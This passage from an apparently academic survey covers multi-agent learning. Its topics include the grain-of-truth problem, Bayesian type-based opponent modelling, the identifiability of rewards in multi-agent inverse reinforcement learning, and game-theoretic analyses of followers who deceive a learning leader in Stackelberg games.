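A designer could easily have added the missing type here. Writing a list that contains the other player's strategy is harder when that player is also a Bayesian learner. Its strategy is a best response to its own beliefs, so the list has to include such best responses too. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that includes the best responses to beliefs over that same set.

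*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small set of strategies that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until a fixed round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. One strategy has no fixed round, so it never defects first. A player who believes that the other is using one of these strategies does best to cooperate until the other seems likely to defect soon and then defect for good, which is also a strategy in the set.

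This no longer holds when tit-for-tat is added to the set. Take the payoffs used earlier, where mutual cooperation earns each player 3, mutual defection earns each 1, and a lone defector earns 5 while the other gets 0. Suppose also that each round counts half as much as the one before. Every strategy in the enlarged set then earns a total of 6 against tit-for-tat, but a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating, starting with defection, earns 6.67. A player who is confident of facing tit-for-tat will therefore choose a strategy outside the set. The designer could add the alternating strategy, but the best response to some beliefs about the larger set may again lie outside it.

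In papers from 1997 and 2005, John Nachbar showed that the difficulty is general. In Wyeth and colleagues' account, four requirements conflict in a broad class of repeated games:

- Each player learns to predict the other's moves.
- The set contains simple variations of its strategies, such as the same strategy with the moves renamed.
- For every strategy that randomises, the set contains a deterministic counterpart, which only makes moves that the randomising strategy would make with more than some minimum probability.
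- Each player always has a strategy in the set that is close to a best response.

The conflict is easy to see in rock-paper-scissors, which belongs to this class. Suppose the learner's strategy is deterministic. The set then also contains the strategy that always plays the move that beats the learner's move. If the opponent uses that strategy, the learner will come to predict its moves, and a best response would win every round. But the learner's own strategy loses every round, so it isn't a best response.

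Randomising doesn't remove the problem. If the learner plays uniformly, the set must contain a deterministic counterpart, say "always rock", and therefore also "always paper". Against an opponent who always plays paper, the learner will come to predict paper and should then play scissors instead of continuing to randomise.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a related obstacle in 2001. Players who strictly maximise their expected payoff randomise only when moves are exactly tied. With a small random amount added to each payoff in matching pennies, exact ties almost never occur, so the players don't randomise. They also can't both predict each other, because a player who knew the other's next move would exploit it.

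These results matter less to an agent that faces a fixed program, because its list doesn't have to include strategies like its own.

### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues get around the impossibility results with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can flip coins. Given a program, an input and a number $p$, the oracle answers whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than $p$. The programs can query the oracle, even about themselves. A program might query whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0, then do the opposite. Any definite answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers at random. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, which makes either answer acceptable.

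The set contains every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can play. It includes best responses, because a program can use the oracle to find which of two actions is worth more. If the two actions are worth the same, the oracle's answer may be random, which is how Bayesian players in matching pennies can end up randomising.

This set violates Nachbar's requirement about deterministic counterparts. For example, in a game with two actions, one strategy uses the oracle in round $t$ to find what the $t$-th program on a list of all programs would do, and then plays the other action. This strategy differs from every deterministic program on the list in at least one round, so none can be its counterpart. Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply because the set is countable, which rules out adding arbitrary real numbers to the payoffs.

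Leike and colleagues proved that players can use these strategies to approach an equilibrium even if they don't know what game they are in. The players use Thompson sampling, which means they pick a hypothesis at random, weighted by their beliefs, follow the best policy for it for a while, then pick again. Purely Bayesian players may fail to approach an equilibrium, because they may avoid an action they wrongly believe would do permanent harm and so never discover the mistake.

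Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the 2016 paper, say that paper didn't fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They prove that Bayesian players with beliefs over this set converge when they repeat a known game.

A computer can approximate a suitable oracle, but it can't calculate how close its current answers are to the final ones. The theorems also put no limit on how long the players take to converge. All the players must use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify in general, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture. Their work is valuable mainly as a proof that Bayesian players can hold consistent beliefs about one another, and it gives little help to a designer who has to choose ten types for a robot to consider.

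### What the beliefs converge to

Beliefs can also go wrong when the true type is among the hypotheses. Albrecht and colleagues extend Kalai and Lehrer's result to games with changing states by treating the environment as an extra player whose moves are the next states. The extended result still requires the other player to keep the same type throughout.

HBA may still never identify the type. Suppose that two types cooperate as long as the agent does. Once the agent defects, the first type switches to permanent defection with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.5. If the agent defects and the other player immediately defects too, even odds become 5 to 1 in favour of the second type. The odds then stay at 5 to 1, because both types now always defect.

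If the other player picks at random in each round between a type that always plays A and a type that always plays B, Bayes' rule eliminates both types once both actions have appeared. HBA's sum rule correctly learns how often the player picks each type in this case.

Albrecht and colleagues prove that the sum rule always does so if, in the long run, no two types choose the same action and none randomises. The rock-heavy and paper-heavy types violate both of these strict conditions, so the sum rule never converged on either one.

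The sum rule can also miss correlations between players' types. If two players always have different types, and each has either of two types half the time, the rule gives all four combinations a probability of 25%, even though two of them never occur. A version that tracks combinations can learn this, but with five other players and ten possible types for each, it has to track 100,000 combinations instead of 50 individual types.

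In poker, a player who folds doesn't show its cards, so an agent can't simply count what its opponent does with each hand. One common method draws a small number of complete strategies from a prior distribution and updates beliefs over only those. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) shows that this method can fail even when the opponent's strategy comes from that distribution and never changes.

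Ganzfried's examples use rock-paper-scissors, although counting the opponent's moves would work there. If the sampled strategies play rock 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, no mixture of them can correctly predict an opponent who plays rock 80% of the time.

The method can fail even when a mixture of the samples would be correct. Suppose the opponent plays uniformly, and the three samples play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Equal belief in all three would give the opponent's exact move probabilities. But Bayes' rule concentrates belief on the one sample that best explains the data by itself. For one rock, one paper and one scissors, the samples' likelihoods are 0.032, 0.018 and 0.030. After 300 rounds with equal numbers of each move, (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) is more than 600 times as likely as the next most likely sample. The learner therefore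 becomes almost certain that the opponent rarely plays rock, so it plays scissors and expects to gain 0.2 a round, but it averages zero.

Ganzfried's remedy searches all possible strategies instead of a sample. It describes the opponent by the probability $y_r$ of each sequence $r$ of its actions, and finds the strategy that maximises

$$\sum_r (\alpha_r - 1)\log y_r + \sum_t \log \sum_{r \in o(t)} q_r\, y_r$$

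The first part is the prior, whose shape depends on the constants $\alpha_r$, and the second is the evidence. The set $o(t)$ contains every sequence consistent with what the agent saw in hand $t$, and $q_r$ gives their relative chances under the deal. After a fold, for example, $o(t)$ includes a sequence for each hand the opponent might have held. The problem is convex, so it is practical to solve.

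Ganzfried proves that the estimate converges to an unchanging opponent's true strategy if the observations make it possible to tell strategies apart and play keeps reaching the situations where those strategies differ.

### When wrong types do no harm

An agent can still succeed when every type it considers is wrong. Suppose it needs to choose the same side as another player once, and that player alternates between left and right, starting with left. The agent considers two types, one that always chooses right and one that repeats left, right, right. Each type predicts the wrong side about half the time, but both correctly predict right in the second round, so the agent succeeds by that round. If the agent instead considered only a type that alternates starting with right, it would choose the wrong side in every round while expecting to succeed.

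Albrecht and colleagues call a list critical if it can trap an agent like this, with the agent repeating actions that it believes will complete the task when only other actions would. They then compare HBA with an ideal agent that always knows the other players' types. If the list isn't critical, they prove that:

- HBA has some chance of completing the task whenever the ideal agent does, as long as each action it chooses has a real chance of leading to completion.
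- HBA is certain to complete the task whenever the ideal agent is, as long as it only enters states that the ideal agent might enter.
- HBA completes the task with the same probability as the ideal agent, as long as it only chooses actions that the ideal agent might choose and doesn't care how long the task takes.

A stronger theorem also guarantees that HBA is just as fast. It applies if the designer can group the states so that both agents move between groups with the same probabilities and no group mixes completed states with uncompleted ones. This relation is a probabilistic bisimulation, and existing software can check for it.

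The types therefore have to be accurate only where a mistake would change the agent's actions in a way that matters. But checking these conditions requires knowing the other players' true types, so the check is of little use for unfamiliar opponents. The theorems also cover completing a task, whereas the learner in rock-paper-scissors was trying to maximise its reward over many rounds.

As a more practical safeguard, Albrecht and colleagues suggest including a type that learns from the other player's moves. If the stuck learner had given 1% of its belief to a type that predicts moves from their past frequencies, starting with a count of one for each move, it would have switched to rock after five scissors. That is only three rounds later than a learner with the exact type on its list.

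### Testing the hypotheses directly

An agent can also test during play whether its beliefs are plausible in absolute terms. Albrecht and colleagues' test treats the list and the current beliefs as a single hypothesis. For the stuck learner, this hypothesis predicts rock with probability 0.45, paper with 0.30 and scissors with 0.25. The test has four steps:

1. Score how well the opponent's actual moves fit the predictions.
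2. Draw an imaginary sequence of moves from the hypothesis, score it in the same way, and average the difference between the two scores over the rounds so far.
3. Draw more imaginary sequences, for instance 50, to learn how large this difference usually is when the hypothesis is true.
4. Reject the hypothesis if the actual difference is too unusual, using a threshold of 1%.

One way to score a move is to divide its predicted probability by that of the most likely move. Each scissors move then scores 0.25/0.45 = 0.56, whereas moves drawn from the hypothesis average 0.79. Another method measures the overlap between the observed and predicted frequencies. A run of scissors scores 0.25, while moves drawn from the hypothesis would score close to 1 in a long match. Gaps this large become harder to explain by chance as the match goes on.

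Albrecht and colleagues tried the test in sets of 1,000 simulated matches, each lasting 10,000 rounds. The opponents chose among 2, 10 or 20 actions with random probabilities that didn't depend on the agent's moves, and half the hypotheses were correct. The test was often right in nearly 100% of rounds, and each update took less than 10 milliseconds on average. The frequency score alone was poor at detecting wrong hypotheses, because these opponents used each action about equally often in the long run. Adding another score largely fixed this, although one combination needed much more evidence when there were many actions.

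The results were less consistent against opponents who reacted to the agent, tested in the same 78 games that Albrecht and colleagues used to study priors. The test was generally accurate when the hypothesis was correct, but its accuracy was mixed when the hypothesis was wrong. An agent that always cooperates, for example, will never see evidence against a hypothesis that is wrong only about how the opponent would respond to defection.

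When the agent acted at random, the test detected wrong hypotheses much better, especially when the opponents were decision trees. Accuracy stayed fairly low for opponents controlled by neural networks, some of which behaved almost identically. Random play also reduces the agent's reward. In this version of HBA, the agent updates its beliefs within the futures it imagines, so it can value an action for what it would reveal. But it imagines only opponents of the types on its list, so it can't plan an experiment to find out whether all those types are wrong.

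If the test keeps rejecting the hypothesis, Albrecht and colleagues suggest trying new types or falling back on a maximin strategy, though they recommend combining the test with other evidence. The stuck learner would stop losing a point a round if it played uniformly, but it would still average zero points against an opponent it could beat every time with rock.

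## Whether behaviour reveals the reward behind it

An observer who tries to infer rewards from behaviour often can't rule out a wrong hypothesis, because it predicts the same behaviour as the right one. Suppose two agents each choose between A and B, and both always choose B. They might be playing the prisoner's dilemma, where A means cooperating and B means defecting, or a simpler game that rewards them only if both choose B.

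| Agent 1, agent 2 | Prisoner's dilemma | Simpler game |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| A, B | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| B, A | 5, 0 | 0, 0 |
| B, B | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In both games, an agent loses a point if it alone switches to A, so (B, B) is a Nash equilibrium. An observer who assumes equilibrium play could not tell which game the agents are playing, however long they played B. The difference matters if the observer can move both agents to A, because each agent's payoff would rise from 1 to 3 in the prisoner's dilemma but fall from 1 to 0 in the simpler game.

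### The rewards that fit an equilibrium

Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe every reward function that fits an observed Nash equilibrium in which no agent randomises. They call these rewards feasible. In outcomes where all the other agents keep to their observed policies, agent $i$'s reward must have the form

$$R_i(s,a) = V_i(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V_i(s') - C_i(s,a)$$

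Here $V_i$ can be any function of the state, and $C_i$ is how much agent $i$ loses by deviating. This loss is zero for the action the agent takes and can't be negative for any other action.

In a one-step game, $V_i$ is the agent's equilibrium payoff. Both games in the table have $V_i = 1$ and a deviation cost of 1. They differ only in what an agent earns when the other agent chooses A, and feasible rewards can take any value there.

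Part of this ambiguity also exists with a single agent. The terms in $V_i$ are a form of shaping, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that, without further assumptions, no amount of data from one environment can rule shaping out. But shaping leaves the best policies in that environment unchanged, whereas the choice of payoffs for outcomes where other agents deviate can change the game's equilibria. For example, if two hunters always hunt a stag together, some feasible rewards make hunting stag the best choice whatever the other hunter does, so the equilibrium where both hunt hares disappears.

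Freihaut and Ramponi consider accepting only rewards that fit every equilibrium of the original game. This would rule out many misleading rewards, but the observer would need to know all the equilibria, and finding even one is intractable in many games.

### What noisy choices add

Agents reveal more when they make noisy best responses, because the frequency of a worse action shows how much worse they consider it. Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma has a noise parameter $\lambda$ of 1. Let $x$ be its payoff from A minus its payoff from B when its partner plays A, and let $y$ be the same difference when its partner plays B. If the partner plays A with probability $q$, the agent's log-odds of choosing A over B are

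$$\log \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = qx + (1-q)y$$

The true differences are $x = 3 - 5 = -2$ and $y = 0 - 1 = -1$. If the partner plays A half the time, the log-odds are −1.5, so the agent plays A about 18% of the time. The observer can infer from this only that $x + y = -3$, which would also be true if $x$ were 1 and $y$ were −4. If the partner plays A 90% of the time, the log-odds are −1.9, so $0.9x + 0.1y = -1.9$. The only solution to both equations is $x = -2$ and $y = -1$.

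This rules out the simpler game, where the log-odds would have been −0.5 and −0.1. But the observer still doesn't know the payoff levels. Suppose both of the agent's payoffs when its partner plays A were 5 points lower, so that (A, A) paid −2 and (B, A) paid 0. The agent would behave the same way against every partner, but moving both agents to A would reduce their payoffs from 1 to −2. The observer can therefore predict how each agent will respond to any partner without knowing whether moving both to A would help them.

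Freihaut and Ramponi extend this reasoning to Markov games with entropy regularisation, where agents play a quantal response equilibrium. They show that a single equilibrium reveals only an agent's rewards averaged over the other agent's actions, and even those averages remain subject to shaping. For two players, the number of samples they need to recover the feasible set to accuracy $\epsilon$ is at most of the order of

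$$\frac{\gamma^2 R_{\max}^2\, |S|\,|A|\,|B|}{(1-\gamma)^4\, \epsilon^2\, \Delta^4}$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. $|S|$, $|A|$ and $|B|$ are the numbers of states and of each player's actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $\Delta$ is the smallest probability that either player gives any action. Halving $\Delta$ multiplies the bound by 16, because the observer learns about bad actions only when a player takes them. The bound also grows exponentially with the number of players. It assumes that the observer can sample what follows any combination of actions in any state.

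Freihaut and Ramponi also favour entropy regularisation because they expect it to leave only one equilibrium. That holds for every game only if there is enough noise. For example, a stag hunt might pay each hunter 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hares and 0 if they split up. With $\lambda = 5$, each hunter chooses stag less than 1% of the time in one equilibrium and almost always in another. An observer could therefore know the rewards exactly and still not know which equilibrium the hunters would reach in a new game.

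### How many partners the observer needs to see

The prisoner's dilemma needed two partner policies. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, calculate how many an observer needs in a Markov game with $M$ states, if the agent makes noisy choices and the observer knows its discount factor:

$$E = \left\lceil \frac{MK - 1}{M - 1} \right\rceil$$

$K$ measures how freely the agent's payoff can depend on its rivals' actions. Three rivals who each enter a market or stay out can act in eight combinations, so $K$ is 8 if each combination can have its own effect. If the rivals' effects simply add up, $K$ is 4. With ten states, the observer needs to see nine rival policies when $K$ is 8 and five when $K$ is 4.

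When payoffs are unrestricted, the observer also needs data from two environments with different transition rules. Without it, the shaping ambiguity remains no matter how many rival policies the observer sees. With suitable data of both kinds, only one overall constant remains unknown. The observer can learn more here than in the one-step example because agents in a Markov game also show which future situations they prefer.

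The policies have to differ enough to give a precise estimate. In the prisoner's dilemma, partners who play A 50% and 51% of the time produce log-odds of −1.50 and −1.51. In principle these two figures determine $x$ and $y$, but an error of 0.01 in one of them would change the estimate of $x - y$ by 1. With partners at 50% and 90%, the same error would change it by only 0.025. Liu and Lin show that reducing the variation between policies to a tenth requires about 100 times as much data if the effects of rivals add up, and about 10,000 times as much if the effects depend on pairs of rivals acting together.

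They applied this to American Airlines and Southwest, using 2,204 quarterly records of US routes where both carriers appear. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the records, so the data contain little about how American behaves when Southwest is inactive. Among the payoff differences that depend on Southwest's actions, even the best measured had a range of plausible values about six times as wide as the range of behaviour observed. Making the two ranges equally wide would take about 35 times as much data.

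### Competitive games with unknown noise

An observer who knows that a game is zero-sum can use both players' behaviour to infer the same set of payoffs. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the players have $m$ and $n$ actions, a quantal response equilibrium gives $m + n - 2$ linear equations. Rock-paper-scissors has nine payoffs but only four equations. The observer therefore needs to know more about the payoffs, for instance that they are a weighted sum of $d$ known features. The weights have a unique solution exactly when the equations place $d$ independent constraints on them, which Liao and colleagues call the rank condition.

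Behaviour may not reveal the reward even when little about the reward is unknown. Suppose someone watching a rock-paper-scissors match knows the rules and wants to learn only how much money is at stake. At equilibrium, both players choose each move with equal probability whatever the stakes, so their play contains no information about the amount. When the rank condition fails, Liao and colleagues estimate the whole set of feasible payoffs instead of choosing one.

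Their equations assume that the observer knows how noisy the players are. But a careful player with little at stake can behave exactly like a careless player with a lot at stake. In the prisoner's dilemma, doubling every payoff and halving $\lambda$ leaves all the log-odds unchanged.

In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) estimate rewards and noise together by assuming that the overall size of the reward weights is known. Given this, they prove that the solution is unique if and only if the rank condition holds and at least one player departs from uniform play. Their estimation errors shrink in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of observations, so halving them takes four times as much data.

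The assumption about size adds information that the behaviour does not contain. Virk and colleagues show that assuming twice the true size doubles the estimated rewards and noise but leaves the relative weights correct. An observer who can intervene could measure the noise instead of assuming a size. If giving an agent one extra point for choosing A raises its log-odds of A by 1, then $\lambda$ is 1.

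### Telling kindness from self-interest

A chef who leaves the cooking pot free for a colleague may want to help, or may just dislike cooking. To find out which, an observer could pair the chef with someone who doesn't need the pot. A helpful chef who likes cooking would now use it, but one who dislikes cooking still wouldn't.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, turn this idea into a theorem. They assume that an agent in a group of $n$ has the reward

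$$R_i(s,a) = r_i(s,a_i) + \frac{w_i}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq i} r_k(s,a_k)$$

where $r_i$ is what the agent wants for itself and $w_i$ is its altruism. A selfish agent has $w_i = 0$, and a spiteful one has a negative value. If the observer sees every agent in two groups that create different enough conditions for it, the agents' behaviour determines their altruism exactly and their own rewards up to a constant. A single extra agent provides enough groups. With three chefs who work in pairs, for instance, each chef belongs to two pairs.

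The theorem assumes that the agents play a quantal response equilibrium, and that each knows what the others want and is equally altruistic towards all of them. It depends heavily on the last assumption, since a chef who helps only friends could behave differently in each pair for reasons the model doesn't include.

Villin and Dimitrakakis's main method first estimates the agents' policies, then favours rewards under which those policies are close to noisy best responses. In random games with groups of three drawn from four agents, its altruism error was 0.024, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. With the same amount of data from one group, the error was 0.352. A second method, which assumes an exact quantal response equilibrium, scored 0.040 with several groups and 0.059 with one. That assumption held in these simulations, and the method was less reliable in games with four players,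 so its low errors probably depend on favourable conditions.

In a simulated kitchen, Villin and Dimitrakakis used the inferred rewards to train a new partner with any chosen level of altruism. All three original chefs were selfish or slightly spiteful. With the main method, making the partner more altruistic reliably helped the remaining chef. With MAMQL, the inverse Q-learning method described earlier, it didn't help and sometimes harmed the chef. An altruistic partner can therefore do harm if the other agent's reward has been inferred wrongly. They had adapted MAMQL to estimate altruism but gave it data from only one pair, so the comparison is mainly evidence for using data from several groups.

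### Learning only what strategy requires

An agent may need to know much less than the full reward function. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study games where a leader commits to a policy and a follower then makes a noisy best response. The leader needs to know the follower's rewards only well enough to choose a good policy. Bergerault and colleagues call this strategic identifiability.

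In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose the leader has always played A half the time and knows only that the follower's log-odds of A are −1.5. Two of the possible explanations lead to opposite strategies:

| Follower's payoff differences | Leader earns by always playing A | Leader earns by always playing B |
|---|---|---|
| $x = -2$, $y = -1$ | 0.36 | 2.08 |
| $x = 1$, $y = -4$ | 2.19 | 1.07 |

More rounds at 50% won't show which row is true, but a short trial at 90% would. The leader never needs to know the follower's payoff levels, because they don't affect the follower's choices.

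Bergerault and colleagues prove that this problem can persist no matter how many observations the leader has. In some games, if the leader observes the follower's responses to only a single policy, no method can guarantee with probability above one half that the leader's loss will be below a certain fixed amount.

Their algorithm therefore chooses the leader's policies to reveal as much as possible about the follower's rewards. If the rewards have $d$ unknown weights, the leader's loss after $K$ rounds is at most of the order of $d/\sqrt{K}$, apart from logarithmic factors. They also prove that no algorithm can do better than the order of $\sqrt{d/K}$ in the worst case, so their algorithm's loss shrinks with $K$ at close to the best possible rate. The approach requires a follower who reacts honestly to each trial policy and an observer who can experiment.

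### Wrong assumptions about rationality

All these results assume that the observer knows how agents turn rewards into actions, except perhaps for the amount of noise. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens when this behavioural model is wrong, given a single agent and unlimited data. A model is robust to a particular mistake if the observer is still guaranteed to infer a reward equivalent to the true one.

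They use two standards of equivalence. The weaker requires both rewards to have the same best policies. The stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which Skalse and Abate prove is true only if the rewards differ by:

- shaping
- multiplying every reward by the same positive number
- moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average.

If an observer assumes perfectly optimal behaviour, any mistake in the model can make the inferred reward fail even the weaker standard. If the observer instead assumes noisy best responses, the inferred reward will have the same best policies as the true reward, as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. It will rank all policies correctly only if the observer's sole mistake is the value of $\lambda$. This suggests the scale problem in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*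 is fairly harmless, since getting the scale wrong doesn't change how policies rank.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 takes 1 point now instead of 1.5 points one step later. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will conclude that the later reward is worth less than 1.11 points, and may wrongly predict that the agent would still choose the 1-point reward if both were available immediately.

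The standard models also fail if the observer has the wrong transition rule. With several agents, an observer who misjudges the other agents' policies has the wrong transition rule, because those policies are part of the environment each agent faces. The theorems don't measure how much harm this does, because they only class two rewards as equivalent or not. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the size of the errors and found that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

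The protection that noisy best responses give with one agent can also disappear when partners change. In the stag hunt, suppose a hunter makes the better choice 90% of the time, regardless of how much better it is. An observer who assumes a noisy best response with $\lambda = 1$ sees this hunter with two partners, one who hunts stag 50% of the time and one who does so 90% of the time. Stag is the better choice with both, so the hunter chooses it 90% of the time, which gives log-odds of 2.2. The observer concludes that stag is 2.2 points better than hare whatever the partner does, and so expects the hunter to choose stag 90% of the time even with a partner who always hunts hare. With that partner, the hunter will actually choose stag only 10% of the time.

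The observer correctly identified the hunter's best action with each partner it saw. Its mistake was to use the exact size of the log-odds to predict the hunter's action with a new partner, so the choice of behavioural model matters most when an observer combines data from several partners.

### When learned rewards transferred to new players

In *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021) tested whether inferred rewards still work when the other agents change. Their method infers each agent's reward separately while holding the other agents' policies fixed. They proved that the observed behaviour is an approximate equilibrium under the inferred rewards.

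They first applied the method to a game of chicken in which one driver always swerves and the other always goes straight. It inferred that the first driver likes swerving and the second likes going straight, each regardless of what the other does. These rewards reproduce the observed behaviour perfectly, but they leave out the danger of a crash. Two drivers with the second driver's inferred reward would both go straight, crash and lose 10 points.

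Fu and colleagues then simulated an auction in which the highest of four bidders tends to win and the winner pays the highest bid. They inferred one bidder's reward with two methods. One trained a neural network to represent the whole payoff function. The other used the auction's known payoff rule and inferred only how much the bidder valued the item on average. Next, they made the three rivals value the item less and let all four bidders adapt. The table shows the bidder's average payoff.

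| What the bidder used | Original rivals | New rivals |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Inferred valuation | 0.252 | 0.458 |
| Inferred neural-network reward | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Copied bidding strategy | 0.208 | 0.386 |

Against the new rivals, the inferred valuation earned 99% as much as the true reward, while the neural network earned 79%, no better than copying the original bids. Fu and colleagues think the network failed because many payoff functions fit the original bids and it learned one that was wrong for other situations. The valuation transferred because the auction's rules already determined the rest of the payoff function, so only one number had to be inferred from the bids. Fu and colleagues suggest that data on the same agent playing against different opponents could also solve the network's problem, but they didn't test this.

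## When other agents fool or attack the learner

Bergerault and colleagues' algorithm for a leader works only if the follower responds honestly to the leader's trial policies. A follower that knows the leader is learning may do better by responding as if it had different rewards.

An opponent can also attack an agent that has finished learning, by studying its fixed policy and searching for situations where it plays badly. These attacks exploit mistakes already in the policy instead of corrupting what the agent learns with false evidence, so a defence against one kind of attack may not protect against the other.

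### A follower who lies about its rewards

Suppose a leader commits to U or D, and a follower sees the choice and answers L or R.

| Leader, follower | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| U, L | 4 | 1 |
| U, R | 0 | 0 |
| D, L | 2 | 3 |
| D, R | 1 | 0 |

A truthful follower answers L to both U and D. The leader learns this and plays U, so the leader earns 4 and the follower earns 1. If the follower instead answers R whenever the leader tries U, the leader concludes that U is worth 0 and D is worth 2. It settles on D, where it earns 2 and the follower earns 3. The follower loses a point by lying each time the leader tries U. But once the leader has settled on D, the follower's honest answer is L, so it can answer truthfully and nothing in later play will expose the earlier lie.

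The follower has to lie more carefully if the leader can commit to a random mixture of U and D. Suppose the follower pretends to prefer R after U exactly as strongly as it prefers L after D. It would then answer L if the leader played U at most half the time, so the leader would play U exactly half the time and earn 3, leaving the follower with 2. If the follower instead pretends to switch to R once the chance of U exceeds 1%, the leader will play U 1% of the time, and the follower will earn 2.98.

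Economists call games in which one player commits first Stackelberg games. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, worked out how much a follower can gain by lying in them. Let $u_L$ and $u_F$ be the true payoffs, $x$ the leader's mixture and $j$ the follower's answer. The follower can make the leader settle on $x$, expecting the answer $j$, exactly when

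$$u_L(x,j) \ge M, \qquad M = \max_y \min_\ell u_L(y,\ell)$$

Here $M$ is the leader's maximin payoff, which is 1 in the example because D earns at least 1 against either answer. The follower cannot push the leader below that by lying, but it can bring about any outcome worth at least 1 to the leader, and it can find the best such outcome for itself in polynomial time.

The lie works because the follower pretends that it would respond to any other commitment in a way that hurts the leader. A suspicious leader could notice the lie if no possible payoffs explained these responses. But Birmpas and colleagues prove that the follower can always find a consistent set of fake payoffs that produces the outcome it wants. Checking the responses for consistency therefore doesn't protect the leader, because a follower who really had those payoffs would respond the same way.

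Fake payoffs might still leave the leader with several equally good commitments, and the follower can't control which one the leader picks. The follower can make its preferred commitment the only best one by giving up an arbitrarily small amount of its own payoff, unless two of the leader's actions tie for best against the same follower response. This assumes that the follower knows the leader's payoffs and always acts according to the fake ones while the leader is learning.

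### What the leader can do about it

In the example, the leader could commit to U and ignore how the follower behaved in the trials. The follower would then have no reason to pretend. But some followers may really prefer to answer U with R. If a fraction $q$ of them do, U yields $4(1-q)$ on average and D yields 2, so ignoring the evidence helps the leader only if $q$ is below one half.

Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, found a way to use the evidence without rewarding deception. They assume the follower is one of several known types and can imitate any of the others. In their example, a ranger patrols one of two areas and a poacher attacks one. The poacher is equally likely to be type A, who gains more from a successful attack on area 1 than on area 2, or type B, who values the areas equally.

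| Patrolled, attacked | Ranger | Poacher A | Poacher B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1, 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 2, 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2, 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

If the ranger knows the poacher is type A, it should patrol area 1 three quarters of the time. Both areas are then worth 0 to the poacher. The poacher attacks area 1, by the usual convention that followers break ties in the leader's favour, and the ranger earns 1/2. If the ranger knows the poacher is type B, it should split its time equally between the areas, which earns it 0. So a type A poacher will imitate type B. It then attacks area 1 while the ranger is there only half the time, and earns 1 instead of 0.

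To counter this, the ranger announces in advance how it will treat each type, and changes which area type B attacks. If it patrols area 1 very slightly more than half the time, type B will prefer area 2. This lowers the ranger's score against type B by only about 0.005 points. But a type A poacher who wants to pass for type B must now attack area 2 as well, where it loses a third of a point on average, so it does better to reveal its true type. The ranger averages 0.2475 over the two types, compared with 0 if it plays the best single strategy against both.

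The remedy depends on the poacher continuing the imitation to the end. Gan and colleagues leave open what happens if the follower stops imitating once the leader has finished learning.

Finding the best announcement is hard when there are many types. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and ten types, a simple method guarantees a tenth of the best possible payoff, and Gan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee much more unless P = NP. The problem becomes tractable if the leader may use a lottery over strategies for each reported type and must always make honesty the follower's best choice. In one of their examples, the lottery also raises the leader's payoff to 2/3, from at most 1/3 without one. These results assume a finite list of types. Birmpas and colleagues let the follower report any payoffs, and say that the leader's best announcement seems very hard to compute in that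 setting.

Lying may do less harm in practice than these examples suggest. In randomly generated games, Gan and colleagues found that even a leader who believed a deceitful follower usually earned nearly as much as it would have from an honest one. The leader's losses grew with the number of follower types, and when some types were more opposed to the leader than others. Deception sometimes helps the leader. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where the leader moves first, a follower who pretends to like mutual cooperation makes it safe for the leader to cooperate, and both do better than if they had defected.

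### Exploiting a shallower reasoner

An I-POMDP agent can't represent the lie of a player who reasons more deeply than it does, so it can't prepare for the lie as a leader who considers the possibility of lying can. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) shows how such a player exploits this limitation and proposes a defence called the ℵ-IPOMDP (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph).

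Their main test is a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way, and if it refuses, both get nothing.

The receiver believes that the sender is one of three simple types. One makes offers at random. The other two want to keep as much as they can, and differ in the smallest share they will settle for. These two start with offers near zero and raise them after a refusal, so the receiver should refuse their low offers. It should accept any offer from the random type, since refusing won't change what that type does next.

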